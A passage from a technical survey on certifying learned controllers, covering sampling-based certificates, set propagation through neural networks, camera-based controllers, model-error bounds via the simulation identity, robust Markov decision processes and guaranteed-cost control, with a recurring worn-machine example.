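They also tested the method on 17 simulated robot and driving tasks. A separate controller, trained to imitate good recorded runs, proposes each action. If a safety network rejects the proposal, the system chooses the action with the lowest predicted cost from ten candidates. The measured average cost was within the limit on every task, and averaged 4 percent of the limit on the robot tasks and 3 percent on the driving tasks. Each task's average comes from 60 runs and does not bound the expected cost. Even if all 60 runs came from one controller and none broke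 a constraint, a violation rate of up to 4.9 percent per run would remain plausible at 95 percent confidence.

### Why a learned function is only a candidate

A proof needs a limit on the largest error over all states, but training reduces the average error over sampled states. El-Hajj and colleagues use batches of 16,384 states. If the average squared error over such a batch is one in a million, the error at one of its states could still be as large as 0.128, and the average does not limit the error at states outside the batch. They also leave open whether training converges, because fitting a network between rounds can undo the shrinkage that the proof relies on.

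A proof that the one-step error is at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere would limit the error in the value to $\varepsilon/(1-0.905)$, or about $10.5\,\varepsilon$, by the same kind of bound as for grids. With $\varepsilon=0.001$, the network could reliably identify an unavoidable failure with a margin of −1 only if the failure was less than about 4.5 seconds away.

Wang and Zhang prove that every state in their learned sets has $k$ safe steps ahead if the system is deterministic and no network overestimates a probability by 0.1 or more. Their experiments don't establish that this error bound holds in every state.

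Either function, if proven valid, would guarantee safety but not bound the cost. If the state also includes the remaining budget, as in the work of Tayal and colleagues, the learned function becomes a candidate for the lowest cost of a path. For expected cost, the candidate is a learned value estimate, as in the previous section. Wang and Zhang train such an estimate to choose their fallback actions, but it predicts costs under the controller that recorded the data, not the one they deploy.

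### Checking a random sample

Scenario optimization turns a limited number of random tests into a statement about untested cases. Suppose an engineer draws $N$ cases at random and records the largest error among them. With confidence at least $1-\beta$, a new case drawn in the same way exceeds that error with probability at most $\varepsilon$, provided that

$$N\ge\frac2\varepsilon\Big(\ln\frac1\beta+d\Big)$$

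where $d$ is the number of quantities fitted to the sample, here 1. For $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\beta=0.001$, this requires about 158 cases. An exact calculation for a single maximum requires only 66. If more than 10 percent of all cases exceeded some error level, the probability that 66 draws all missed them would be less than $0.9^{66}=0.00095$. Neither number depends on how many state variables the system has.

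Conformal prediction gives a similar guarantee from fewer cases. If ten errors are drawn independently from the same distribution, the tenth is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. It therefore exceeds the largest of the other nine with probability at most 10 percent. But this probability is an average over possible samples of nine, so for a particular sample, the chance that a new error exceeds the largest of the nine could be much higher. Scenario optimization uses $\beta$ to limit the chance of drawing such a sample.

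*From Global to Local* (Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-level method based on scenario optimization to check a learned controller for a simulated race between two drones. The controller's drone has to get ahead of its opponent without flying too close to it or hitting the gate.

For the global level, they draw pairs of nearby starting states and run the same commands from both. At each time step, they record the largest distance between the two runs over all pairs. They then simulate the controller from a chosen state and reduce its margins at each step by the recorded distance times the fastest rate at which the margins can change. If the overtaking is still safe with the reduced margins, they certify the nearby states.

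The global level is conservative, so they refine it while the drone flies. They place a ball around the nearest point on the edge of the certified region and simulate the controller from random states inside it. If a run fails, they shrink the ball to exclude its starting state and draw a new sample, repeating this until every run in a sample succeeds. The learned controller flies the drone inside the certified regions, and elsewhere a planner that compares many simulated action sequences tries to steer the drone back into a certified region.

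From 500 random starting states, this combination won more races safely than the learned controller alone, the planner alone or any other method tested. Training took 30 minutes and the global sample took less than a second. In flight, a decision took 126 milliseconds on average, although the drone needs one every 100 milliseconds.

A sample of 158 pairs is too small for the global certificate, because it covers the distance at only one time step and the certificate relies on the distances at every step of a run of about thirty steps. If each step can separately fail in 10 percent of cases, there may be no guarantee for all thirty together. Fitting all thirty distances at once makes $d=30$ and requires about 740 pairs. The global certificate also shows only that suitable commands exist from the nearby states, since the second run of each pair replays the commands of the first, and the learned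 controller might choose different ones.

Smith and colleagues leave open how repeated attempts affect the confidence at the local level. Each attempt uses a new sample and wrongly passes with probability at most $\beta$, so the probability that any of ten attempts wrongly passes is at most $10\beta$, or 1 percent here.

Both statements apply to states drawn as in the test, and Smith and colleagues point out that states in flight do not arise that way. The errors permitted on 10 percent of states can also all fall in one important region. For example, the worn machine spends about 9 percent of its steps in Worn. If an engineer sampled states in that proportion, a certificate with $\varepsilon=0.1$ could be valid and still be wrong about Worn every time.

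These certificates concern safety and reaching a target, but sampling can also bound costs. If an engineer runs the machine's controller 66 times from Normal, the highest cost observed gives a tail bound. With 99.9 percent confidence, the probability that a new run exceeds that cost is at most 10 percent.

For expected cost, the engineer can use Hoeffding's inequality, since every run from Normal costs between 10 and 82.9. With 99.9 percent confidence, the expected cost is at most the measured average plus

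$$72.9\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln 1000}{2N}}$$

The controller's true cost is 1.09 below the operator's limit of 15. Reducing the added term to 1.09 takes about 15,500 runs, regardless of the number of state variables. The result applies only to the simulated model and the chosen starting state or distribution. The range of possible costs must be established by a separate argument.

### Pushing sets through networks

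A calculation with sets covers every state in them, including those that a sample would miss, but keeping the sets small is difficult. Suppose a vehicle is between 1 and 2 units from where it should be, and each command $u=-0.6x$ changes its position from $x$ to $x+u$. The true next position is $0.4x$, which is between 0.4 and 0.8. A calculation that stores only ranges combines positions from 1 to 2 with commands from −1.2 to −0.6 and gets −0.2 to 1.4. After another step, it gets −1.04 to 1.52, although the true range is 0.16 to 0.32. The calculated range widens by 60 percent per step while the true range narrows by 60 percent, because the calculation does not keep track of how the command depends on the position.

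Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning*, preserve that dependence by storing each set as

$$c+Az+I$$

where $z$ contains the initial uncertainties and time, $A$ is a matrix that records how each state variable depends on them, and $I$ is an interval for everything the linear part misses. To pass such a set through a neural network, they use CROWN, an existing method that encloses a network's outputs between linear functions of its inputs. They require both linear functions to have the same slope, so the result again has the form above. For 72 state variables, $A$ has only 5,256 entries.

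In a test with 128 random starting sets and ten steps, their program was about 100 times as fast as applying CROWN to all the steps jointly, but its sets were slightly larger. For a simulated swarm of six coupled drones with 72 state variables, it enclosed the positions over 100 steps in 0.2 seconds. Its ranges were on average 1.37 times as wide as those from 100,000 simulated runs. The simulated ranges are somewhat too narrow, so the true ratio is smaller.

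The calculated sets grow over long periods. For a neural controller flying one drone, the median volume of the calculated set was 1.9 times that of the simulated set over the original period and 18.6 times over a period five times as long. The longer-period median excludes the 42 percent of runs in which the calculated set became infinite. Splitting the starting sets into eight parts reduced that median to 6.2 times and the share of runs with infinite sets to 24 percent.

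The program also calculates how the size of the reachable sets changes with the network's weights or with a planned action. Shen and Chou use this to penalize large sets during training. The resulting networks performed almost as well as ordinary ones and had much smaller reachable sets. In planning, they add a penalty when a set enters a forbidden area. They also ran the planner on a real robot arm that pushed a T-shaped block, and it chose actions about ten times per second.

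This planner adds up costs along a single predicted path and uses the sets only for constraints, so it doesn't bound the cost. An engineer could get a worst-case bound by adding up the largest cost in each set, as described earlier for forward reachable sets. Shen and Chou note that their guarantees apply to the learned dynamics, not to the real system.

### Controllers that use a camera

A camera adds thousands of dimensions even when the system has only a few state variables. No formula gives the image that the camera would record in each state, so engineers train another network, a surrogate for the camera, to generate it.

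Earlier surrogates also took random numbers as input to make their images more varied. A proof must cover every value of those numbers, so it includes many images that the camera would never produce. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, remove the random input, so each state gives exactly one image. During training, they give more weight to the pixels that change the controller's action most when covered up. They also penalize differences between the controller's actions on the generated image and on the real one.

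Tests of the method covered three standard control tasks and a simulated car braking behind a stopped vehicle. For each set of starting states, the method calculates a lower and an upper bound on the safety margin. If both are positive, every run from the set is safe, but if zero lies between them, the set remains undecided. Over 20 steps, the gap between the bounds was 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a surrogate that used random numbers. For balancing a pole on a cart, the gap fell from 0.963 to 0.014. The controller's actions on the generated images were also 1.6 to 16.9 times closer to its actions on real ones.

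When a set remains undecided, Geng and colleagues split it. Cutting along the widest dimension is often inefficient, because much of the looseness comes from the range of images. If simulations suggest that all states in the set have the same verdict, they try cutting it along each state variable, simulate a run from the centre of each half, and choose the variable for which the controller's actions differ most. In the pole task, which has four state variables, this left 8.2 percent of the starting states undecided after 800 seconds, compared with 21.9 percent when they halved every dimension. In the braking task, which also has four state variables, 55.6 percent remained undecided.

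These certificates bound a safety margin rather than a cost, though the reachable sets could again give a worst-case cost. Geng and colleagues state that the certificates hold only for the loop with the surrogate camera, and they leave transfer to the real system for future work.

A worst-case bound can be far above the expected cost, as it is for the worn machine, so set propagation could help more by checking an upper certificate for expected cost. The engineer would divide the state space into cells and use linear bounds like CROWN's to prove the inequality throughout each cell, much as Zhi and colleagues do around their grid points. But for the two drones, dividing each variable's range into just ten intervals would produce a trillion cells.

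## How an error in the world model changes the cost bound

Every certificate so far bounds the controller's expected cost in a world model, but its expected cost on the real system may be higher. If the worn machine's true wear probability is 0.15 instead of 0.10, the trained controller's expected cost rises from 13.91 to 15.60, above the operator's limit of 15. An engineer who knows how the model might be wrong can bound this increase without building a new model for every possible error.

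### The simulation identity

Write $c$ and $P$ for the real system's costs and transition probabilities, $\hat c$ and $\hat P$ for the model's, and $V$ and $\hat V$ for the controller's expected cost in each. Both $V$ and $\hat V$ satisfy a Bellman equation. Subtracting the model's equation from the real one, then adding and subtracting $\gamma\sum P\hat V$, gives

$$V(s)-\hat V(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big[b(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\big(V(s')-\hat V(s')\big)\Big]$$

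where

$$b(s,a)=c(s,a)-\hat c(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\big(P(s'\mid s,a)-\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\big)\hat V(s')$$

The function $b$ is the model residual, which is the model's error in one step, measured in units of cost. Its first part comes from wrong costs and its second from wrong transitions. A wrong transition affects $b$ only if it changes the expected future cost.

The equation for $V-\hat V$ is the Bellman equation of the real system with $b$ in place of the cost. Its solution is therefore the expected discounted sum of the residuals over a real run. To write that sum as an average, we need the controller's occupancy, the discounted share of time it spends in each state and action:

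$$d(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb P(s_t=s,\ a_t=a)$$

The shares add up to 1, and the probabilities are those of the real system. The result is the simulation identity:

$$V(s_0)-\hat V(s_0)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}d(s,a)\,b(s,a)$$

In *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, Ariq and Ahmad (2026) give this form for returns instead of costs and call it standard. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Dual-Frontier* that, over a fixed number of undiscounted steps, the error is the sum of the steps' average residuals.

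The idea goes back to Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, although their "Simulation Lemma" is a bound rather than an identity. They studied a program that explores an unknown system, and they needed to know how accurate its estimates must be before it can rely on them. If every payoff and every transition probability is within $\alpha$ of the truth, the lemma guarantees that every policy's return is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, provided that $\alpha$ is at most of the order

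$$\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{N\,T\,G}\Big)^2$$

for $N$ states, $T$ steps and a largest possible return of $G$. The proof sets aside runs that use very unlikely transitions, then compares the probabilities of the remaining runs in the two systems.

For the machine, an allowed error of 1.09 would require transition probabilities accurate to about 1.6 billionths, and a constant left out of this figure makes the requirement even stricter. This bound was good enough for Kearns and Singh, who only had to show that the necessary accuracy grows polynomially with the size of the problem, but an engineer with a limit to meet needs a much tighter bound.

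### Three bounds for one wrong number

When the true wear probability is 0.15, the model is wrong only about what follows Normal. It moves 0.05 of probability from Worn to Normal, and its values for those states are 18.25 and 13.91. The residual in Normal is therefore

$$b(\text{Normal})=0.9\times0.05\times(18.25-13.91)=0.195$$

and it is zero everywhere else. With the true wear probability, the controller's occupancy is 86.8 percent in Normal, 12.1 percent in Worn, 0.1 percent in Failed and 1.0 percent after the run has ended. The identity gives an increase of 0.868 × 0.195/0.1 = 1.69, which takes 13.91 to 15.60.

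In practice, nobody knows the true occupancy, but the average residual cannot exceed the largest residual. If the residual is at most 0.195 in every state, the increase is at most 0.195/0.1 = 1.95. The same argument justifies adding a constant to a value estimate to make it an upper certificate.

An engineer who knows only the size of the transition error has to assume the worst about its direction. The size is usually measured by total variation, the largest difference between two distributions in the probability of any event. Here it is 0.05. Moving 0.05 of probability can change an average by at most 0.05 times the difference between the highest and lowest values. The machine's values run from 0 after the run has ended to 100 in Failed, so the bound is 0.9 × 0.05 × 100/0.1 = 45.

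| Bound on the increase | What the engineer has to know | Increase | Wear probability up to which it proves the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transition error times span | size of the error | 45 | 0.101 |
| Largest residual | size and direction of the error | 1.95 | 0.128 |
| Simulation identity | also the true occupancy | 1.69 | 0.132 |

The last column gives roughly the highest wear probability at which the model's cost plus the bound stays within 15. With the span bound, the engineer would have to know the wear probability to within about 0.001. With the residual, an error of 0.028 is acceptable, close to the true tolerance of 0.032.

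The certificate (14.5, 19, 100) from the earlier section satisfies the inequality for Normal only up to a wear probability of 0.111, while (15, 19.22, 100) satisfies it up to 0.132 and still proves the limit. If the wear probability is the number in doubt, it is therefore better to search for a certificate with as much slack as possible in Normal than for the tightest bound in the model.

The limit of 15 is still achievable when the wear probability is 0.15, because a controller that always repairs a Worn machine has an expected cost of 14.76. This controller meets the limit up to a wear probability of 0.159. An engineer who discovers the error can therefore retrain the controller without renegotiating the limit.

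The residual can be positive or negative, so errors can cancel. Suppose the true wear probability is 0.15 but a repair costs 4 instead of 5. The cheaper repairs save 1.15 over a run, so the controller costs 14.45 and meets the limit after all. Replacing the true occupancy with the model's gives the wrong increase. In the model, the machine spends 90.8 percent of its time in Normal, and combining that share with the model's values gives an increase of 1.77 instead of 1.69. The identity also holds with the two systems exchanged, but then the values must come from the real system.

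### Why general bounds are so large

Many published bounds are larger than 45 because they use only the largest cost of a step. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) gives the standard proof, which bounds the range of the value function by the largest reward divided by $1-\gamma$. For the machine, this range would be 1,000, as if it could fail at every step, and the bound on the increase would be 450. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears twice in this bound, once for the length of the run and once for the range of the values. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that errors in the reward are less severe because they are multiplied by this factor only once.

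*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) improves on the standard result with a bound that grows less than in proportion to the transition error. To see why this is possible, imagine running the machine and its model side by side and matching their random outcomes as often as possible. They part with probability at most 0.05 at each step, so after $t$ steps they have parted with probability at most $1-0.95^t$. If each later step can differ by up to 100, the difference in cost is at most

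$$100\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}0.9^t\,(1-0.95^t)=310$$

The standard bound of 450 effectively counts some runs as having failed more than once. The improved bound is still too large to verify a limit of 15. Knowing that the machine fails at most once, which makes the span 100, helps far more than improving the proof.

A longer horizon makes all three bounds in the table worse. With a discount factor of 0.99, the controller's expected cost is 132.5 in the model and 144.9 with the true wear probability, an increase of 12.4. The bound on this increase is 16.3 using the residual and 672 using the span.

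Zhu and colleagues prove that the size of the transition error is not a reliable measure of its effect. An arbitrarily small error can reverse the ranking of two actions with nearly equal values, and the model can give every policy's value exactly even when the total variation is 1, its maximum. For example, a model might predict that the left bearing will wear when it is always the right one that wears. If both bearings cost the same to repair and fail equally often, the residual is zero.

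Comparing two controllers is often easier than bounding the cost of one, because the two cost estimates may share an error that cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The model understates the cost of the trained controller by 1.69 and the cost of the one that always repairs by 1.45, but it understates the difference between them by only 0.24. Ariq and Ahmad tested this with 45 learned controllers for each of two simulated robots, a cheetah and a walker. The learned models ranked the controllers much as the simulator did, with rank correlations of 0.96 and 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement. Cancellation does not help when checking a controller against a cost limit, because the limit is a fixed number without the model's error.

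### Counting only the errors the controller meets

The machine spends most of its time in the state affected by the wear error, so ignoring occupancy made little difference. Suppose instead that the wear probability is right, but continuing with a Worn machine leads to failure with probability 0.3 instead of 0.2. The residual for this action is 0.9 × 0.1 × (100 − 18.25) = 7.36, which is 38 times the residual from the wear error. Dividing it by 0.1 gives a bound of 73.6. The true increase is only 0.31, because the controller is in Worn and chooses to continue just 0.42 percent of the time.

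*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu et al., 2026) similarly objects to uniform guarantees because one badly modelled transition can dominate a worst-case bound even if it doesn't matter in most successful runs.

An on-policy error bound weights each transition error by the probability that the controller actually gets there. Sengupta (2026), in *Depth or Description?*, proves such a bound for an agent that asks questions and then stops. Let $\delta_s$ be the total variation between the true and the fitted probabilities of the next answer in state $s$, and let $D$ be the span of the fitted values. The error in the policy's value is at most

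$$D\,\sum_{s}\mathbb P(\text{reach }s)\,\delta_s$$

plus any error in the reward for stopping, weighted in the same way. For the machine, the same weighting with discounted visits lowers the span bound for the failure error from 90 to 0.38. For the wear error, it only lowers it from 45 to 39, because the problem there is the span.

Sengupta compared this bound with one based on the error in the full joint distribution, which counts every possible combination of answers and labels, including those the agent never asks about. The test was a small simulation:

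- Each case consists of five random bits. The label says whether the first three contain an odd number of ones, and in some settings it is flipped with probability 0.15 or 0.30.
- The agent can ask for up to three bits, at 0.03 or 0.10 each. It then predicts the label or abstains, earning 1 for a correct prediction and losing 1 for a wrong one.
- The agent plans with a model fitted to 128, 1,024 or 8,192 samples. Five methods of choosing questions give five policies for each model.

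For each pair of policies, the model prefers the one with the higher value in the model. A bound certifies this preference if the difference in value exceeds the errors that the bound allows for both policies together. The table gives the number of preferences that each bound certified:

| Training data | Preferences in the model | Full-joint bound | On-policy bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the true source | 772 | 275 | 452 |
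| With labels unrelated to the bits | 565 | 0 | 132 |

None of the preferences that the on-policy bound certified was wrong. But these counts depend on the true probabilities, which Sengupta knew only because the cases were simulated. With a separate validation sample in place of the true probabilities, the bound certified 100 of the 772 preferences when that sample was the same size as the training sample, and 244 when it was eight times as large.

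Most of that loss comes from estimating the one-step errors rather than how often the agent reaches each state. Sengupta also proves a version that works backward through the fitted model and needs only a bound on the error at each step, not the true probability of reaching each state. With the exact one-step errors, this version certified 451 preferences instead of 452. An engineer could use the same kind of recursion to bound cost by adding the error bound to the controller's cost in the model. The test did not cover that use, and its problems were far smaller than a typical control task.

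### Robust Markov decision processes

Another approach is to put the possible errors into the Bellman equation itself. In the robust Markov decision processes from the first section, an opponent picks the costliest next-state distribution from a set $\mathcal P(s,a)$ for each state and action. The worst expected cost of a fixed controller then satisfies

$$V(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big[c(s,a)+\gamma\max_{p\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,V(s')\Big]$$

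The maximum inside the brackets is called the inner maximization. If the wear probability can range from 0.05 to 0.15, the opponent chooses 0.15, because Worn has a higher expected cost than Normal. The solution is 15.60, the exact cost under the worst model in the set. The engineer can find it by repeated substitution, as for a single model, because each round still shrinks differences between candidate functions by a factor of $\gamma$.

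The result depends heavily on the shape of the set. Suppose the set instead contains every distribution within a total variation of 0.05 of the model's distribution for Normal. The opponent can now take 0.05 of probability from the lowest-cost outcome and give it to the highest-cost one, so a Normal machine can fail without wearing first. The equation for Normal becomes

$$N=1+0.9\,(0.85N+0.1W+0.05\times100)$$

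and the equation for Worn stays the same. The worst cost is now 38.87. The error is no larger than before, but the residual has grown from 0.195 to 3.87. The span bound of 45 has to cover this case too, which explains much of its size.

No controller can meet the limit of 15 throughout this set, since even always repairing has a worst cost of 38.64. A 0.0016 probability of going straight from Normal to Failed is enough to make the trained controller miss the limit. The engineer therefore needs a reason to exclude sudden failures, or strong evidence that they are rare. A short maintenance log without sudden failures does not provide that evidence.

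*Robust Markov Decision Processes* shows that if the set of possible transition probabilities is estimated from data, the worst-case cost bound holds in the real system with at least the probability that the set contains the true values. A set built to have 95 percent confidence therefore gives a bound with at least 95 percent confidence. The result gives no confidence level if the engineer chose the set's width because it seemed reasonable.

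### Independence between states

The robust Bellman equation assumes rectangularity, meaning that the opponent chooses the distribution for each state and action separately, so the model set contains every combination of these choices. Without this assumption, the worst choice in one state could restrict the choices in another, so taking a separate maximum in each state would be wrong.

As noted in the first section, separate choices overstate the worst cost when one cause, such as the machine's oil, affects several probabilities. Suppose the operator doesn't know which of two oils is in the machine:

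| Case | Wear probability | Failure probability when a Worn machine continues | Trained controller's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin oil | 0.13 | 0.1 | 14.55 |
| Thick oil | 0.07 | 0.3 | 13.04 |
| Worst of each, chosen separately | 0.13 | 0.3 | 15.33 |

The controller meets the limit with either oil. A rectangular set includes the third case, which no oil can produce, so the robust calculation rejects the controller. Here the engineer can evaluate the controller with each oil, but that stops working when many uncertain numbers depend on each other.

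Finding the worst cost over a linked set is hard in general, even for a single fixed policy. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* proves this using the problem of finding a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. Each point becomes a state with no choice of action. The opponent sets the transition probabilities along the network's links, but the probabilities of entering each state must add up to 1, which ties the states together.

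The policy earns a reward of 1 on each visit to the start state, so the opponent tries to delay its return. With $n$ states, the average return time is at most $n$ steps, and the policy's reward is lowest when every return takes exactly $n$ steps. The opponent can achieve this only if the network contains a route through every state. Calculating the worst reward would therefore show whether such a route exists, which is an NP-hard problem. No known method solves all such problems in reasonable time as they grow. According to *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026), even approximating the worst cost is NP-hard without some restriction on the set of possible world models.

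Weaker restrictions allow some links and still permit efficient calculation:

| Restriction | What the opponent chooses separately | Example of a link it allows |
|---|---|---|
| State-action rectangular | each state and action | none |
| State rectangular (s-rectangular) | each state | a total error of 0.05 shared between repairing and continuing in Worn |
| Factor rectangular (r-rectangular) | each of a few underlying distributions, which all transitions mix in known proportions | one unknown oil effect that appears in both Normal and Worn |

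Neither of the last two classes contains the other. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* combines them by using shared factors for some states and separate choices for the rest. The oil example fits the factor model only if the same underlying distributions can represent both effects. Sets outside these classes are harder to handle because they have no robust Bellman update that shrinks differences in each round, as *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) explains.

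Links between errors in different states also affect whether a cost limit is achievable. When errors are linked, a controller that remembers earlier results can learn which model it is in. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* gives an example with two buttons. One always leads to a state with reward 1 and the other to a state with reward 0, but the controller doesn't know which is which. After visiting either state, it returns to the buttons. A controller without memory can do no better than press them with equal probability, for an expected return of 2.37 at $\gamma=0.9$. A controller that remembers the first result can press the rewarding button from then on, which raises the expected return to 4.29.

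So a calculation that considers only memoryless controllers could wrongly rule out an achievable limit. Under the rectangularity assumptions above, some memoryless controller is optimal against the worst case. For more general sets, there may also be no single controller that is best for every mix of starting states.

### Guaranteed cost control

Control engineers have a similar method for linear systems with quadratic costs. Let the real system be

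$$x'=(A+\delta A)\,x+(B+\delta B)\,u$$

where $\delta A$ and $\delta B$ are the unknown errors. The controller is $u=-Kx$ and each step costs $x^\top Qx+u^\top Ru$. *Guaranteed Cost Approach to Robust Model Predictive Control of Uncertain Linear Systems* (2016) calls this a guaranteed cost controller if one sequence of certificate matrices works for every permitted error. Over unlimited time, a single matrix $P$ can be enough, and the cost from $x_0$ is then at most $x_0^\top Px_0$.

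To write the condition, let $\bar A=A-BK$ be the model's dynamics under the controller, and let $\bar Q=Q+K^\top RK$ give the cost of a step. The combined error is $\delta A-\delta B\,K=H\Delta E$. The known matrices $H$ and $E$ describe where the error can enter and how large it can be, while $\Delta$ can be any matrix that never increases the length of a vector. With a discount factor, the condition for $P$ is

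$$\gamma\,(\bar A+H\Delta E)^\top P\,(\bar A+H\Delta E)-P+\bar Q\preceq0\quad\text{for every permitted }\Delta$$

This is the upper-certificate inequality again, but it has to hold for infinitely many matrices. A technique called the S-procedure reduces it to one inequality. Let $w=\Delta Ex$ be the signal that the error feeds into the system. Since $\Delta$ cannot increase length, $x^\top E^\top Ex-w^\top w$ is never negative. The certificate is therefore valid if some number $\lambda\ge0$ satisfies

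$$\begin{bmatrix}\gamma\bar A^\top P\bar A-P+\bar Q+\lambda E^\top E & \gamma\bar A^\top PH\\ \gamma H^\top P\bar A & \gamma H^\top PH-\lambda I\end{bmatrix}\preceq0$$

As in the matrix inequality for neural controllers, the terms with $\lambda$ sum to a nonnegative number, so the other terms, which form the certificate inequality, sum to at most zero. For fixed $K$, the search for $P$ and $\lambda$ is a convex optimization problem. When the error has several separate parts, *Optimal Guaranteed Cost Control of Discrete-Time Linear Systems subject to Structured Uncertainties* (2018) gives each part its own weight in an undiscounted version of this inequality.

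The vehicle from the earlier sections uses the command $u=-0.6x$, and each step costs $x^2+u^2$. With $\gamma=0.9$ and the model $x'=x+u$, its cost is $1.589x_0^2$. Suppose the real vehicle follows $x'=(1+\delta)x+u$ with $\delta$ between −0.1 and 0.1. Then $\bar A=0.4$, $\bar Q=1.36$, $H=0.1$ and $E=1$. Choosing $P=1.76$ and $\lambda=0.08$ gives

$$\begin{bmatrix}-0.0666 & 0.0634\\ 0.0634 & -0.0642\end{bmatrix}$$

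Both diagonal entries are negative and the determinant is positive, so the inequality holds and the cost is at most $1.76x_0^2$. The true worst case within the range is $\delta=0.1$ at every step, which gives a cost of $1.755x_0^2$, so the bound is only slightly above this. If $\delta$ could reach about 0.65, the discounted cost could be infinite and no $P$ would satisfy the inequality.

This guarantee assumes that the error stays within a known bound and is proportional to the state and the command, which excludes a constant push from the wind. The error can still change from step to step, as in a rectangular model set.

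The method can also cover some dynamics that the model leaves out. *Guaranteed Cost LQG Control of Uncertain Linear Quantum Stochastic Systems* (2008) adapts a classical guaranteed-cost result to quantum systems. It notes that in the classical case, $\Delta$ can be a stable linear system whose amplification stays within a limit. Such a $\Delta$ has its own internal state, so it could represent a motor that responds with a delay.

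Random disturbances need a separate assumption. Köhler and Zeilinger (2024), in *Predictive control for nonlinear stochastic systems*, bound the expected cost of a controller that replans at every step. They assume that the noise is independent over time, with mean zero and covariance within a known limit, but its distribution can otherwise be unknown. Unlike guaranteed cost control, their method requires known dynamics.

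We can combine the two kinds of uncertainty for the vehicle. A variance of at most 0.01 adds at most 0.9 × 1.76 × 0.01/0.1 = 0.158 to the bound, by the earlier formula for random pushes. The expected cost is then at most $1.76x_0^2+0.158$ for every $\delta$ in the range and every such noise distribution, including those with occasional very large pushes.

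## Evidence that the world model is close enough

The bounds in the previous section all assume a limit on the model's error, such as a wear probability of at most 0.15. An engineer has to either establish that limit from data or measure the controller's cost directly on the real machine.

### Measuring the cost or measuring the model

Suppose the operator wants 95 percent confidence that the trained controller meets the limit of 15. To measure the cost directly, the engineer runs the machine $N$ times from Normal and averages the costs. Every run costs between 10 and 82.9, so by Hoeffding's inequality the expected cost is at most the average plus

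$$72.9\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2N}}$$

If the average is 13.91, this term can be at most 1.09, and getting it that low takes about 6,700 runs. The engineer can stop each run after 100 steps, because the remaining steps add at most 0.003 to the discounted cost. The runs still require up to 670,000 steps in total.

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the costs, but most runs cost much less than 82.9, and the standard deviation is only 5.3. The empirical Bernstein inequality also uses the measured variance and needs about 1,000 runs. The usual normal approximation gives 64, but it is unreliable here because 58 percent of batches that small contain no failure in the first ten steps.

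To check the model instead, the engineer counts how often a Normal machine wears out. The controller meets the limit up to a wear probability of 0.132, or 0.1317 before rounding. If 10 percent of the observed steps end in wear, the engineer needs

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}}\le0.0317$$

which takes about 1,490 steps in Normal. An exact binomial calculation needs only about 330. This is far cheaper than measuring the cost because the model supplies everything else, including how often a Worn machine fails and what a failure costs.

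The result holds only if the rest of the model is right. For example, the model assumes that a Normal machine never fails without wearing first, but a 0.0016 probability of such a sudden failure would break the limit. To rule out a probability that high, the engineer needs about $n = 1{,}900$ steps without a sudden failure, which brings $(1-0.0016)^n$ down to 0.05.

Each of these calculations uses up the whole margin, so the engineer can't simply combine them. If $p$ is the wear probability and $q$ the probability of a sudden failure, the Bellman equations give a cost of at most 15 when

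$$3.80\,(p-0.1)+76.5\,q\le0.1205$$

Showing this with 95 percent confidence takes about 5,500 steps in Normal without a sudden failure, if we bound $p$ and $q$ with 97.5 percent confidence each.

The model also assumes that a Worn machine fails with probability 0.2 when the controller lets it continue. A rough estimate is enough because the controller rarely lets a Worn machine continue, and it would meet the limit even if the probability were 0.56. Two failures in twelve such cases would rule out a probability that high, and the controller takes about 2,500 steps to produce twelve cases.

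But suppose the maintenance log comes from an older controller that always repaired Worn machines. The log contains no continued steps, however long it is, so the failure probability could be 1. The trained controller's expected cost could therefore be 16.25, and the engineer could not certify it from this log.

Evidence about the model remains valid after the controller is retrained, whereas a measured cost applies to only one controller. Zhu and colleagues tested this in small simulated worlds, where a single set of 664 real samples was enough to check 200 proposed changes of behaviour. Checking each change separately took 350,400 samples.

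### Error bounds from data

For a system with finitely many states, an engineer can put a confidence set around the observed transition frequencies. Zhu and colleagues use a set that covers all state-action pairs at once. With $D$ states, $m$ state-action pairs and $n$ independent samples of each pair, all the true distributions are within a total variation of

$$a_n=\sqrt{\frac{D\ln2+\ln(4m/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

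of the observed ones, with confidence $1-\alpha$.

This set is much too wide for the machine, which has four states, counting the end of the run, and four state-action pairs. Total variation allows the whole error to be in the probability of sudden failure, so $a_n$ must be below 0.0016. At 95 percent confidence, that takes about 1.7 million samples of each pair. Bounding the wear probability and sudden failures separately took 5,500 steps. The difference arises because an event that never occurs in $n$ steps has a probability of at most about $3/n$, while $a_n$ shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

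Continuous systems have infinitely many states, so the engineer has to assume something about how the system behaves between observations. *Formal Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process Regression* (Skovbekk, Laurenti and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the dynamics are smooth. The paper uses a Gaussian process, which predicts an unknown function from nearby observations and gives each prediction a spread that is small near data and larger elsewhere. It derives a bound on the prediction error from the spread, divides the state space into cells, and converts the bound into an interval for each transition probability. The result is an interval Markov decision process like the one Bacci and Parker build for neural controllers.

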